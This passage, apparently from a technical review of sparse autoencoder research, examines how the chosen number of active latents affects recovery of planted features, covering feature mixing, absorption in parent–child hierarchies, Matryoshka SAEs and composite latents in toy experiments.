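The smaller model has five perpendicular features, two of which are active on average. Feature 0 is correlated with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution, with each latent along its own feature, so a bad starting point can't explain the result. When they trained it at an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution. Latents 1 to 4 each took on a positive component of feature 0 when the correlation was 0.4, and a negative one when it was −0.4.

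They then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 at the same L0, and measured mixing as the average cosine similarity between feature 0 and latents 1 to 4. Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative, and was absent at zero correlation. The decoder-bias calculation in the previous section predicts this pattern. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) observed this effect of the bias in an SAE with one latent and two independent features. The latent matched one feature exactly, while the bias contained the other at a strength of 0.2, its firing probability.

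In a second sweep, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso held the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and varied L0 between 1.7 and 2.0. Mixing got steadily worse as L0 fell. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the planted features too little for systematic analysis.

That collapse is more drastic than the theory of small tilts suggests. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents miss about a tenth of the features present. If feature 0 appears on 40% of inputs overall and on 60% of those where another latent fires, the best small tilt for that latent is only about 0.03, or less than two degrees. At an L0 of 1.7, it is below 0.05. Feedback probably accounts for the rest of the collapse. Once latents 1 to 4 represent part of feature 0, latent 0 can be inactive on more inputs, which leaves more of feature 0 for the others to represent.

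### Fifty features at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18

The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. Their strengths have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and their firing probabilities fall in even steps from 0.345 for feature 0 to 0.05 for feature 49. A random correlation matrix links each feature to many others, some positively and some negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but the probabilities they state add up to 9.9, so the probabilities used in the experiment were presumably about a tenth higher.

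SAEs with 50 latents were trained on 15 million samples. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the planted features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several correlated features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

To compare reconstruction, they took the SAE trained at an L0 of 11, whose latents match the planted features, and lowered its L0 to 5 without retraining. This is in effect the ground-truth SAE limited to five active latents. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower at the same L0 even though its directions are wrong.

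With 11 features present and five latents active, the SAE omits six features per input on average. BatchTopK drops the weakest six elevenths, whose squared strength averages about 0.80. The expected error is therefore $6 \times 0.80 \approx 4.8$, close to the measured ground-truth figure of 4.88.

Most of the advantage of the SAE trained at 5 must come from its mixed directions rather than its decoder bias. It could learn a bias that made up for the omitted features, while the ground-truth SAE had no useful bias. But by a rough calculation that is not from the paper, the best constant bias would lower the ground-truth SAE's error only from 4.8 to about 4.0, still far above the 2.73 of the SAE trained at 5.

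### The two curves

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the comparison over a range of L0 values, this time with a hand-built ground-truth SAE. At each value, they trained a new SAE and set the ground-truth SAE to the same L0 without changing its weights.

Below an L0 of 11, the trained SAE explained more variance than the ground-truth SAE. The relative gap was widest at an L0 of 1 or 2, where the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much, although their latents had almost nothing in common with the planted features. Each active latent in the ground-truth SAE can restore only one feature, so every missing latent adds an error of 0.8 to 1. A mixed latent restores parts of several features that tend to occur together. In the comparison at an L0 of 5, each missing latent added only $2.73/6 \approx 0.46$ on average to the trained SAE's error.

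At an L0 limit of 11, the curves meet because the trained SAE has learned the planted features and both SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. Above 11, the ground-truth SAE has no error left to remove, so a trained SAE can at best equal it. The ground-truth SAE's actual L0 stays at 11 because latents whose features are absent have pre-activations of zero. At a limit of 18, an SAE can tie with the ground-truth SAE at a near-perfect score even if some of its latents are wrong.

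The relation between reconstruction and recovery therefore depends on L0. Below the true L0, the wrong dictionary gets a better reconstruction score than the correct one, and above it, reconstruction scores can fail to distinguish the two. Good reconstruction went with good recovery only around the true L0.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A defender of the usual plot could object that no dictionary can be right at an L0 of 5 when inputs contain 11 features. The ground-truth SAE was never meant to run under that limit. Its directions are correct, but each latent has to stay silent on more than half of the inputs that contain its feature. Precision is 1 and recall is about 0.45, so its latent F1 is

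$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.45}{1 + 0.45} \approx 0.62 .$$

Someone who only wants the most accurate description of an input in five terms should prefer the SAE with an error of 2.73.

The objection is partly right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged recovery by the directions of the latents and did not report F1 for the two SAEs, so the reversal holds for directions, but nobody has shown that it holds for when the latents fire in this experiment. The result also doesn't mean that squared error is a bad measure at every L0, since the trained SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features.

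But the objection holds only if the experimenter knows the true L0, and on a language model nobody does. Researchers treat low L0 values as legitimate, and usually as more interpretable. A sparsity–reconstruction plot doesn't show the L0 below which better reconstruction can mean more mixing of correlated features. If one SAE design beats another at a low L0, the researcher can't tell from the plot whether it found better features or combined correlated ones more effectively. And most people who train SAEs on language models intend to read each latent as a concept, so correct directions matter more to them than a compact description.

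### Why too few active latents do more damage than too many

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that when L0 is too low, the pressure described in Theorem F.2 to mix features acts on nearly every latent at once. This fits what they saw at an L0 of 5. The data has so many correlations that hardly any latent has a feature unrelated to all the others.

The latents for frequent features are probably affected most because they use the most of the L0 budget. A latent that fires whenever feature 0 is present uses about 0.35 of the budget, against 0.05 for feature 49. Spreading most of feature 0 across the other latents therefore frees seven times as much of the budget as doing the same with feature 49.

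When L0 is too high, the true dictionary still has the lowest possible error. Nothing pushes a correct latent away from its feature, but wrong dictionaries can do equally well. Suppose that latent 1 points along $f_1$ and latent 2 along $(f_2 - f_1)/\sqrt{2}$. An input with only feature 2 can be written as

$$f_2 = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{f_2 - f_1}{\sqrt{2}} + f_1 ,$$

so the two latents together reconstruct it exactly. They also reconstruct $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ exactly, with encoder directions $f_1 + f_2$ and $\sqrt{2} f_2$. The price is one additional active latent whenever feature 2 appears without feature 1. For two independent features of average frequency in the 50-feature model, that adds about 0.17 to L0. An SAE at 18 has seven active latents to spare, enough for about forty such mixtures.

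Whether a latent ends up correct at a high L0 therefore depends on which solution training happens to reach, and many latents do end up correct. However, a plot of decoder directions may overstate how well the latents recover the features. In the example, latent 1 has exactly the right decoder direction, but it also fires on every input that contains feature 2 without feature 1, so it is a poor detector of feature 1.

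### Starting too low and starting too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the 50-feature model to test whether an SAE that starts training at the wrong L0 recovers once L0 is corrected. L0 started too low in some SAEs and too high in others, then moved linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps. The SAEs that started too high learned the planted features, but those that started too low did not fully recover.

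The account of the two errors suggests why. As L0 falls towards 11, the SAE loses the extra active latents it needs to use mixtures such as $(f_2 - f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and only the true dictionary can reconstruct the input without error. Many latents are already correct, and training can now reduce the error by correcting the rest. When L0 instead rises to 11 from below, the SAE reaches 11 with every latent mixed. To separate two features, it has to change several latents together, and changing only one may raise the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that too low an L0 can trap an SAE permanently in a poor local minimum.

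"Permanently" may be too strong, because a longer run might have repaired more of the damage in the SAEs that started with L0 too low. The paper gives two batch sizes for the toy experiments, 500 and 1,024. With 15 million samples, a batch size of 1,024 gives fewer than 15,000 steps, which is not enough for the 25,000-step change in L0. A batch size of 500 gives 30,000 steps, which would leave only 5,000 at the correct L0. The SAEs that started too low would then have spent five sixths of their training under a limit that rewards mixing. However, those that started too high had the same 5,000 steps and needed no more.

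The asymmetry matters for how people train SAEs. Methods with a sparsity penalty usually start with a weak penalty and increase it, so L0 starts high and falls, which is the safer direction. Anyone who adjusts L0 during training to find a good value would also do better to start high and lower it.

### JumpReLU SAEs settle near the true L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used a method that Anthropic published in 2025 to train JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model. The L0 of these SAEs depends on a penalty coefficient. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of coefficients, although they had expected it to fall smoothly as the coefficient rose. Only very weak or very strong penalties moved it far from 11.

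The form of the penalty helps to explain this. It is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,|a_i|\,\|w_i\|\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $w_i$ its decoder direction and $c$ a constant. With $c = 4$, the value they used on language models, a latent that restores a feature of strength 1 contributes $\tanh(4) \approx 0.999$. A stronger activation would add almost nothing, so the penalty is close to a count of active latents, and the loss is roughly the squared error plus $\lambda_s$ times L0.

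With this loss, latents beyond the eleventh bring no improvement, and even a small coefficient makes it worth switching them off. Going below 11 is worthwhile only if the saving exceeds the additional error. The true dictionary has a loss of about $11\lambda_s$, and the mixed dictionary from the BatchTopK run at 5 would have one of about $2.73 + 5\lambda_s$. The mixed one wins only if

$$\lambda_s > \frac{2.73}{6} \approx 0.46 .$$

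Other mixed dictionaries may beat the true one somewhat earlier, but the true one should still have the lowest loss over a broad range. This calculation only compares losses and doesn't guarantee that training finds the solution with the lowest one.

The toy data make this easier than it would be elsewhere, because all 50 features have nearly the same strength and so become worth dropping at about the same coefficient. If strengths varied widely, the weak features would drop out at lower coefficients than the strong ones, and L0 would probably fall more gradually.

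The tendency of L0 to settle near the true value helps only people who train JumpReLU SAEs, who are a minority. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recommends the method to people who have given up on JumpReLU, and says that most practitioners use BatchTopK because it is much easier to train. BatchTopK keeps L0 at the value the experimenter chose, even if that value is wrong.

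### Overlapping features and too few latents

All the results so far come from perpendicular features. Language models presumably store features in superposition, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried features that overlap. In the five-feature model, they gave the features small positive and negative overlaps and trained at an L0 of 1.9, because with overlapping features an L0 of 1.8 damaged the SAE too much. The sign of the mixing again followed the sign of the correlation, with some noise.

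For the larger model, they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions and trained five SAEs with different seeds at each L0. They used the average overlap between the SAE's decoder directions as a proxy for mixing, since it rises when many latents contain the same feature. The overlap was lowest at roughly the true L0 of 11, even though the theory doesn't guarantee a unique description in this setting. Fifty directions in 40 dimensions must include a pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.07, and the coherence condition for 11 active features requires less than $1/21 \approx 0.05$. They did not report how well the ground-truth SAE reconstructs here, so the results with superposition show how mixing varies with L0 but don't test the reversal.

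They also left out unbalanced correlations, which they expect to matter, and features that aren't directions, such as concepts that a language model arranges in a circle. A dictionary of single directions has no correct latent for a circle, so it is unclear what the true L0 would mean.

The toy data are also much denser than real SAE activity. About a fifth of the 50 features are active on a typical input. In *Position*'s experiments on the small language model Pythia-160M, the SAEs had 16,384 latents and a target of 20 to 640 active latents, which is at most 4%. Theorem F.2 does not require a minimum density, but the amount of mixing could be quite different at 4% than at 20%.

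The last variant uses SAEs with fewer latents than there are features, as is probably the case for SAEs on language models. Such an SAE can't represent everything in the input even with the right number of latents active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature model, at L0 values from 1 to 20. They reasoned that such an SAE does best by tracking the 25 most frequent features, since these account for most of the error. On average, 7.6 of those features are active.

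The latents were indeed cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, and mixing was more severe at much lower or higher values. Even the cleanest latents contained parts of the features beyond the first 25, because an SAE that is too narrow also hedges. The right L0 therefore depends on both the data and the SAE. If a researcher knew that 11 features were active in the data and trained a 25-latent SAE at an L0 of 11, that L0 would be too high by almost half. A wider SAE on the same activations should generally have a higher L0, so when narrow and wide SAEs are compared at the same L0, that L0 may be wrong for at least one of them.

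### SAEs with a limit on every input

Two experiments by other researchers used plain TopK SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test. Neither experiment compared a trained SAE with the ground-truth SAE at the same L0.

*Position* reports a sweep over $k$ from 2 to 16, with five runs at each value, using 40 random directions in eight dimensions. Every input had exactly eight active features, and the SAEs had 40 latents. MCC peaked at $k = 8$ and fell sharply below that and gently above, much as in the BatchTopK experiments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any eight independent directions in eight dimensions can express any input. Many dictionaries could therefore in principle reconstruct the data perfectly, and even with the true dictionary the code would not be unique. Even so, recovery peaked at the right $k$.

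Bal (2026) tested larger excesses of active latents in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal first trained a small network to compress 32 features, each present on 5% of inputs, into eight dimensions. The network kept 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations, with three seeds for each $k$. Bal counted one of the 22 features as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

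| $k$ | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

On average only 1.1 of the 22 features are present at once, so every $k$ in the table is too high. As $k$ rose from 4 to 13, the loss fell by a factor of more than thirty, while the share of features recovered fell from all of them to almost none. Under this criterion, 128 random directions in eight dimensions would recover about 11% of the features, so the SAE with the best reconstruction was no better than random at finding them.

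The SAEs have different L0 values and would be points on one curve in a sparsity–reconstruction plot, so this is not a reversal. In Bal's data, the two scores agree at nearly equal L0. An SAE with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 4.4 had a loss of 0.0143 and recovered 77% of the features, while the TopK SAE with an L0 of 4 had a lower loss and recovered more features.

Bal's results limit the rule that many latents stay correct when L0 is too high. The SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had exactly one latent per feature, and their L0 was at most a few times too high. Bal's had almost six latents per feature, and at $k = 9$ and 13 more latents were active than there were dimensions, so nearly any dictionary could reconstruct the data. *Position* recommends erring high, with a $k$ of 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated number of active features. In Bal's SAEs, recovery was still complete when $k$ was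 nearly four times the average number of features present, well above that range, but it had dropped by half at between five and six times.

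## Small experiments with features nested in hierarchies

In the 50-feature experiments, features were correlated but could each occur alone, and SAEs with the right L0 recovered them. The right L0 less reliably leads to recovery when one feature occurs only together with another. For example, the absorbing pair $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructed every input exactly with fewer active latents than the true dictionary.

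### One latent in place of two

The word "short" starts with S, so whenever a language model's "short" feature is present, its "starts with S" feature should be present too. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. An SAE with a separate latent for each needs two active latents on the word "short". It can use one instead by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent. The encoder can then learn to leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S, and the reconstruction is still exact.

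Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this pattern absorption and reproduced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always with a strength of 1. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million samples. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping its overall rate at 5%, and the SAE learned this instead:

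| Latent | Fires on | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0 without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 0 + feature 1 |
| 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 3 |
| 3 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 |

The L0 of each dictionary is the sum of its latents' firing rates. In the true dictionary, each latent fires whenever its feature is present, so L0 is $0.25 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.40$. In the absorbing dictionary, latent 0 does not fire on the 5% of inputs that contain both nested features, so L0 is $0.20 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.35$. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the absorbing one has the better sparsity–fidelity score, although its latent 0 misses a fifth of the occurrences of its feature and its latent 1 has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with feature 1.

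JumpReLU SAEs kept L0 near the true value in the 50-feature model, but they may not do so on the nested data. There, their penalty should favour an L0 of 0.35 over the true 0.40 at any coefficient, because the absorbing dictionary activates fewer latents without increasing the error.

### From fewer latents to better reconstruction

Between SAEs with the same L0, the saving would appear as a difference in reconstruction. Suppose the four-feature data also contained a fifth, independent feature that fires on 5% of inputs, and L0 could be at most 0.40. The absorbing dictionary could use the 0.05 it saved to represent the fifth feature and still reconstruct everything. The true dictionary would need an L0 of 0.45, so it would have to leave out one active feature on 5% of inputs, which would give a mean squared error of 0.05.

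Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE in this situation. Their data had 12 perpendicular features of strength 1. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, the child fired on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features fired independently on 15% of inputs. The true L0 is therefore $0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14$, while an absorbing dictionary needs only 1.90. They set $k = 2$, between these two values, and the SAE learned a clear absorption pattern.

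They explain that absorption lets such an SAE reconstruct better at a given $k$, but they do not report the reconstruction error. It can be calculated from the firing rates, assuming 12 latents, no biases and random choices between equal activations:

| At an L0 limit of 2 | True dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.14 | 0 |
| Explained variance | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 1.00 | 0.98 |
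| F1 of the parent's latent | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Latent F1 (average) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

This is a reversal, but it is barely visible in the two averages because absorption affects only two of the 12 latents. Of these, only the parent's latent has a lower F1 score, since it now misses 60% of the occurrences of its feature. Anyone looking for absorption should check the latents of general features one by one.

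The reversal occurs only when the L0 limit is below 2.14. At or above that value, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so a comparison at matched L0 gives a tie. The run at $k = 2$ therefore can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of too low an L0, which distorts latents even without a hierarchy. The hierarchy does allow a wrong dictionary to reconstruct perfectly, whereas the mixed latents in the 50-feature model only reduced the error.

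### How training gets there

L0 falls only once the parent's latent is completely silent on inputs with the child, so it is not obvious why gradual training should find this solution. Chanin and colleagues answer this for the L1 penalty with a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption, $\delta = 0$, to full absorption, $\delta = 1$. For a parent $f_0$ and a child $f_1$, the encoder directions are $f_0 - \delta f_1$ and $f_1$, and the decoder directions are $f_0$ and $f_1 + \delta f_0$. On an input with both features, the latents activate at $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

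$$(1-\delta)f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1 .$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If both features occur with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of the two activations is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10} .$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises (from 0.30 to 0.25 with the four-feature model's rates), so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

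The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which would be an unfair advantage under an L1 penalty. But the result also holds if the direction must have unit length. The child's latent then activates at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the sum of activations on an input with both features still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that under an L1 penalty, separate latents for a parent and its child cannot be optimal. The argument uses a condition that every optimal pair of latents must meet. It rescales the second latent's activations by subtracting their mean over all inputs and then dividing by that mean, so that "off" becomes −1. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these rescaled values on inputs where the first latent is off.

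When a parent is absent, its child is always absent too, so the only value in the range is −1. The condition then holds only if the cosine similarity is 1, which would make the two directions identical. Absorption removes this problem because the two latents fire on different inputs. In the four-feature model, the absorbing latent is sometimes on while the parent's latent is off, so the range runs from −1 to $(1-0.05)/0.05 = 19$ and includes the required value, −0.71.

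Dorrell's result concerns ideal dictionary learning, where an optimiser chooses the activations directly, but a simple encoder like the one above can also produce the absorbing code. Dorrell also describes absorption as a form of feature splitting, in which a general latent breaks up into several specific ones. The parent's latent becomes one of these specific latents and represents the cases the others don't cover. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a "dog" feature has four breeds, and one latent represents Border Collies while another represents the other three.

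### Uneven strengths and occasional exceptions

Absorption is complete in the four-feature model only because the parent always has the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues gave the parent's strength a variance of 0.1, the absorbing latent could no longer supply the right amount of it every time, and the parent's latent fired weakly to make up the difference. They call this partial absorption. With the child at a strength of 1, the latents activated as follows:

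| Strength of parent | Child's latent | Parent's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.00 |

These numbers imply that the child's latent always supplies about 0.78 of the parent, and that the parent's latent adds the rest when the parent's strength is higher than that. If the strengths are normally distributed with a variance of 0.1, the parent's strength is below 0.78, and its latent inactive, on only about a quarter of the inputs with both features. L0 then falls by about 0.01 instead of 0.05. Full absorption would reduce L0 further, but it would leave an error whenever the parent's strength differed from the average.

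They also tried a child that fired without its parent 5% of the time. The absorption was weaker, and when both features were present, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 0. This partial absorption doesn't lower L0, and it makes reconstruction slightly worse because the child's latent adds some of the parent to inputs that contain only the child. From the activations they list, the squared error on those inputs is about 0.09. A sparsity–reconstruction plot would therefore correctly rank this SAE slightly below the true dictionary. The L1 penalty favours partial absorption because it depends on the size of activations, but the plot measures sparsity only by how many latents are active. So reconstruction at a given sparsity conflicts most with recovery of the true features when the child never fires without its parent and the parent's activation strength is steady.

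### Is the absorbing dictionary wrong?

One argument for the absorbing dictionary is that the data never contain the child alone. Every input with at least one of the two nested features is either $f_0$ or $f_0 + f_1$, and a dictionary with one direction for each of these cases uses fewer active latents on average than the planted pair. In the comments on the forum post *matryoshka sparse autoencoders*, one participant argues similarly that data with a parent and two children form three clusters, and that a latent for each cluster would be a reasonable result. The participant adds that the field has no good answer for how SAEs should behave in such cases.

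The defence is sound for the activations alone, since nothing in them marks $f_1$ as a separate direction. But if a later layer uses the "starts with S" direction, it does so for "short" just as for any other S word, so a latent that doesn't fire on "short" misrepresents what the layer receives. The problem is also hard to notice, because the latent looks right on nearly every example a researcher is likely to inspect.

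### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption works because the parent's latent can rely on the child's latent being there. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, remove this certainty. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which covers the whole dictionary. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

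$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary term. Each such group of first latents is a prefix, and the prefixes nest like Russian dolls.

In the four-feature model, a prefix that contains the parent's latent but not the child's has a squared error of 1 on an input with both features, because it can't reconstruct the child. If absorption also stops the parent's latent from firing on that input, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to this prefix's average error, which strongly favors solutions in which the parent's latent keeps firing.

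Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on 20 planted features arranged in a tree, in which a child can fire only if its parent does. They trained a plain SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, for 40,000 steps. At every step they drew ten prefixes at random for the Matryoshka SAE, always including the full dictionary, and they steered its L0 towards the true value of about 1.23. In the plain SAE, a parent's latent stopped firing when a child was present, and the decoder directions of parents and children overlapped heavily. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents kept firing, and each latent closely matched its own planted feature.

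They do not give reconstruction scores for this experiment, or the L0 of the plain SAE, so the experiment does not show that the plain SAE reconstructed better. If both SAEs ran at the true L0, even a perfect dictionary could at best have matched the plain SAE's reconstruction. At a lower L0, the plain SAE should have reconstructed better. The reason, according to Nabeshima's post, is that an absorbing SAE needs one active latent for a parent and child together and any other SAE needs two, so a method that removes absorption will probably explain less variance at a given L0. On a language model, Bussmann and colleagues did find slightly worse reconstruction than with BatchTopK, as they had expected.

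### What the nested prefixes cost

The Matryoshka SAE recovered the toy features imperfectly. According to the comments on *matryoshka sparse autoencoders*, most runs succeeded, but in some runs one or two latents got stuck. Even in good runs, the latents for parent features contained a little of each child feature, and those for child features contained a small negative amount of their siblings.

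A commenter traced this to the short prefixes with a smaller test. A parent feature fired on 30% of inputs. Each of its two children fired on 40% of those inputs, and the children never fired together. An SAE with a single latent, which is effectively the shortest prefix, learned the parent plus a weaker component of both children.

Without biases, a latent along the parent alone has a mean squared error of 0.24. Tilting it towards the children reduces the error to 0.14 at best, with a direction proportional to $f_0 + 0.43 f_1 + 0.43 f_2$. The tilt also explains the negative components. When child 1 is present, the parent's latent wrongly adds some of child 2, and the latent for child 1 has to subtract it. When the parent appears alone, no latent can remove the unwanted child components, so some error remains even with the full dictionary. A plain SAE with the directions $f_0$, $f_0 + f_1$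 and $f_0 + f_2$ would reconstruct all these inputs exactly with one active latent each, so it very probably has the better score on this small tree.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and that adjusting the weight of each prefix in the loss can improve the balance without removing either problem.

The design also assumes that training puts parents before children, but the same commenter points out that a child with a much higher strength could come first. For example, a parent that fires on 30% of inputs at a strength of 2 accounts for a squared error of 1.2, while a child that fires on 15% at a strength of 10 accounts for 15. The child would then take the early latent and probably absorb the parent after all. The commenter did not test this, and such cases may be rare in language models.

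*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) repeats the comparison with 11 parent features, three of which have three children each, and siblings that have overlapping directions. Plain ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs again showed feature absorption, although each had a fixed L0 target. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings. An SAE that picks latents one at a time, based on what the previous ones left unexplained, recovered both the parent-child and sibling structure unless the siblings overlapped strongly.

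That success may not carry over to larger problems, since SAEs that pick latents in sequence recovered features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's large benchmark. Picking latents in sequence also still rewards absorption, because an absorbing latent would cover a parent and child in one step instead of two. The paper scores its toy SAEs by how well the overlaps between their latents match those between the planted features, and does not report their reconstruction errors.

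### When one general latent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also derives a threshold for absorption, but uses the term for nearly the opposite effect, in which a latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children and the distinctions between the children disappear.

Their data have a parent direction $v$ and child directions $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. With $k$ children active, the input is

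$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. The cost of a code is its squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. Zhang and colleagues compare two codes. One uses a latent for every active child, makes no error and costs $\lambda k$. The other uses only $v$, with an activation of $k$. It misses all the $r_i$, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$, and costs $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The parent alone is at least as cheap if

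$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} \qquad (k \ge 2).$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.50 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. When more children are active, the parent replaces more latents, so a weaker penalty is enough.

The child directions in this model already contain the parent, so a code that uses only the $u_i$ is what Chanin and colleagues would call full absorption. Separate latents for $v$ and the $r_i$ would also reconstruct $x$ exactly, but they require one more latent, giving a loss of $\lambda(k+1)$, so they are never optimal. The threshold is the point at which an SAE that has merged the parent into its children would get a lower loss by dropping the children.

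The theorem's threshold also comes from comparing only two codes. With two active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, a single child latent has an error of 0.45, against 0.50 for the parent's latent. Both codes use one latent, so the parent's latent alone never gives the lowest loss, however strong the penalty. With three active children, a single child latent has an error of 1.30 and the parent's latent has an error of 0.75, so the parent's latent alone can give the lowest loss.

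The threshold also does not apply directly to TopK SAEs, as Zhang and colleagues note. A sparsity penalty increases the loss for each active latent, so the SAE can accept more reconstruction error in order to use fewer latents. A hard limit adds no penalty for latents within the limit. If the limit is at least $k$, the child code has no error, so the parent code cannot achieve a lower loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Crossing the threshold is also not a reversal at matched L0, because the parent code has fewer active latents and a larger error.

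They checked the formula on synthetic data in 30 settings, and it predicted the switch to within 15% in each. This check computed the losses of the same two codes on each sample, so it confirms the algebra and the averaging over inputs but doesn't test what an SAE learns. Trained TopK SAEs, the better test, switched within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAEs kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for what distinguishes the children.

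## Small experiments in which one latent stands for several features

Absorption requires a child feature that rarely or never fires without its parent. A composite latent can improve an SAE's score even when each of the features it combines sometimes occurs alone, as long as they occur together often enough.

### A latent for a common pair

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considered three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. Till argued that an L1 penalty can favour a dictionary with one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, one for the pair and none for feature 3. An input with features 1 and 2 then needs one active latent instead of two. A simple encoder can compute these latents. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the features are present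 and 0 otherwise, at most one of the pre-activations $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is positive for any input.

Till gave no numbers, but the condition is easy to work out for perpendicular features of strength 1 and decoder directions of unit length. Let the pair occur with probability $p_{12}$ and feature 3 with probability $p_3$, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty coefficient. Till's dictionary has a lower loss than the true one if

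$$p_{12}\left[(2-\sqrt2)\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right] > p_3\left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The left side is the reduction in penalty on the pair, and the right side is the loss added by ignoring feature 3. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the SAE has a lower loss without feature 3 if the feature is less than 0.41 times as common as the pair. At $\lambda = 0.2$, this threshold falls to about an eighth. A weaker penalty therefore protects rare features, but Till doubted that any setting would both protect them and keep the latents sparse enough to be readable.

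The same dictionary can also reconstruct better than the ground-truth SAE at the same sparsity. Suppose features 1 and 2 each appear on 40% of inputs and appear together on 30%, while feature 3 appears on 3%. Without biases, Till's dictionary has an L0 of 0.50 and a mean squared error of 0.03. The ground-truth SAE needs an L0 of 0.83 to represent every feature. Limited to 0.50, it omits an average of 0.33 features per input and has an error of 0.33. This reversal lasts until the ground-truth SAE's L0 reaches 0.80.

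With a fourth latent, the SAE would have room for feature 3. Till replied that features 1 and 2 may occur in varying proportions, in which case the SAE could use the extra latent for another mixture of them. Till offered this as an explanation of feature splitting. Researchers at Anthropic had found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, and still narrower ones in wider SAEs. Perhaps the model has one feature for "the" and one for each subject, and a wider SAE has room for more combinations of them.

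### Composed features in two dimensions

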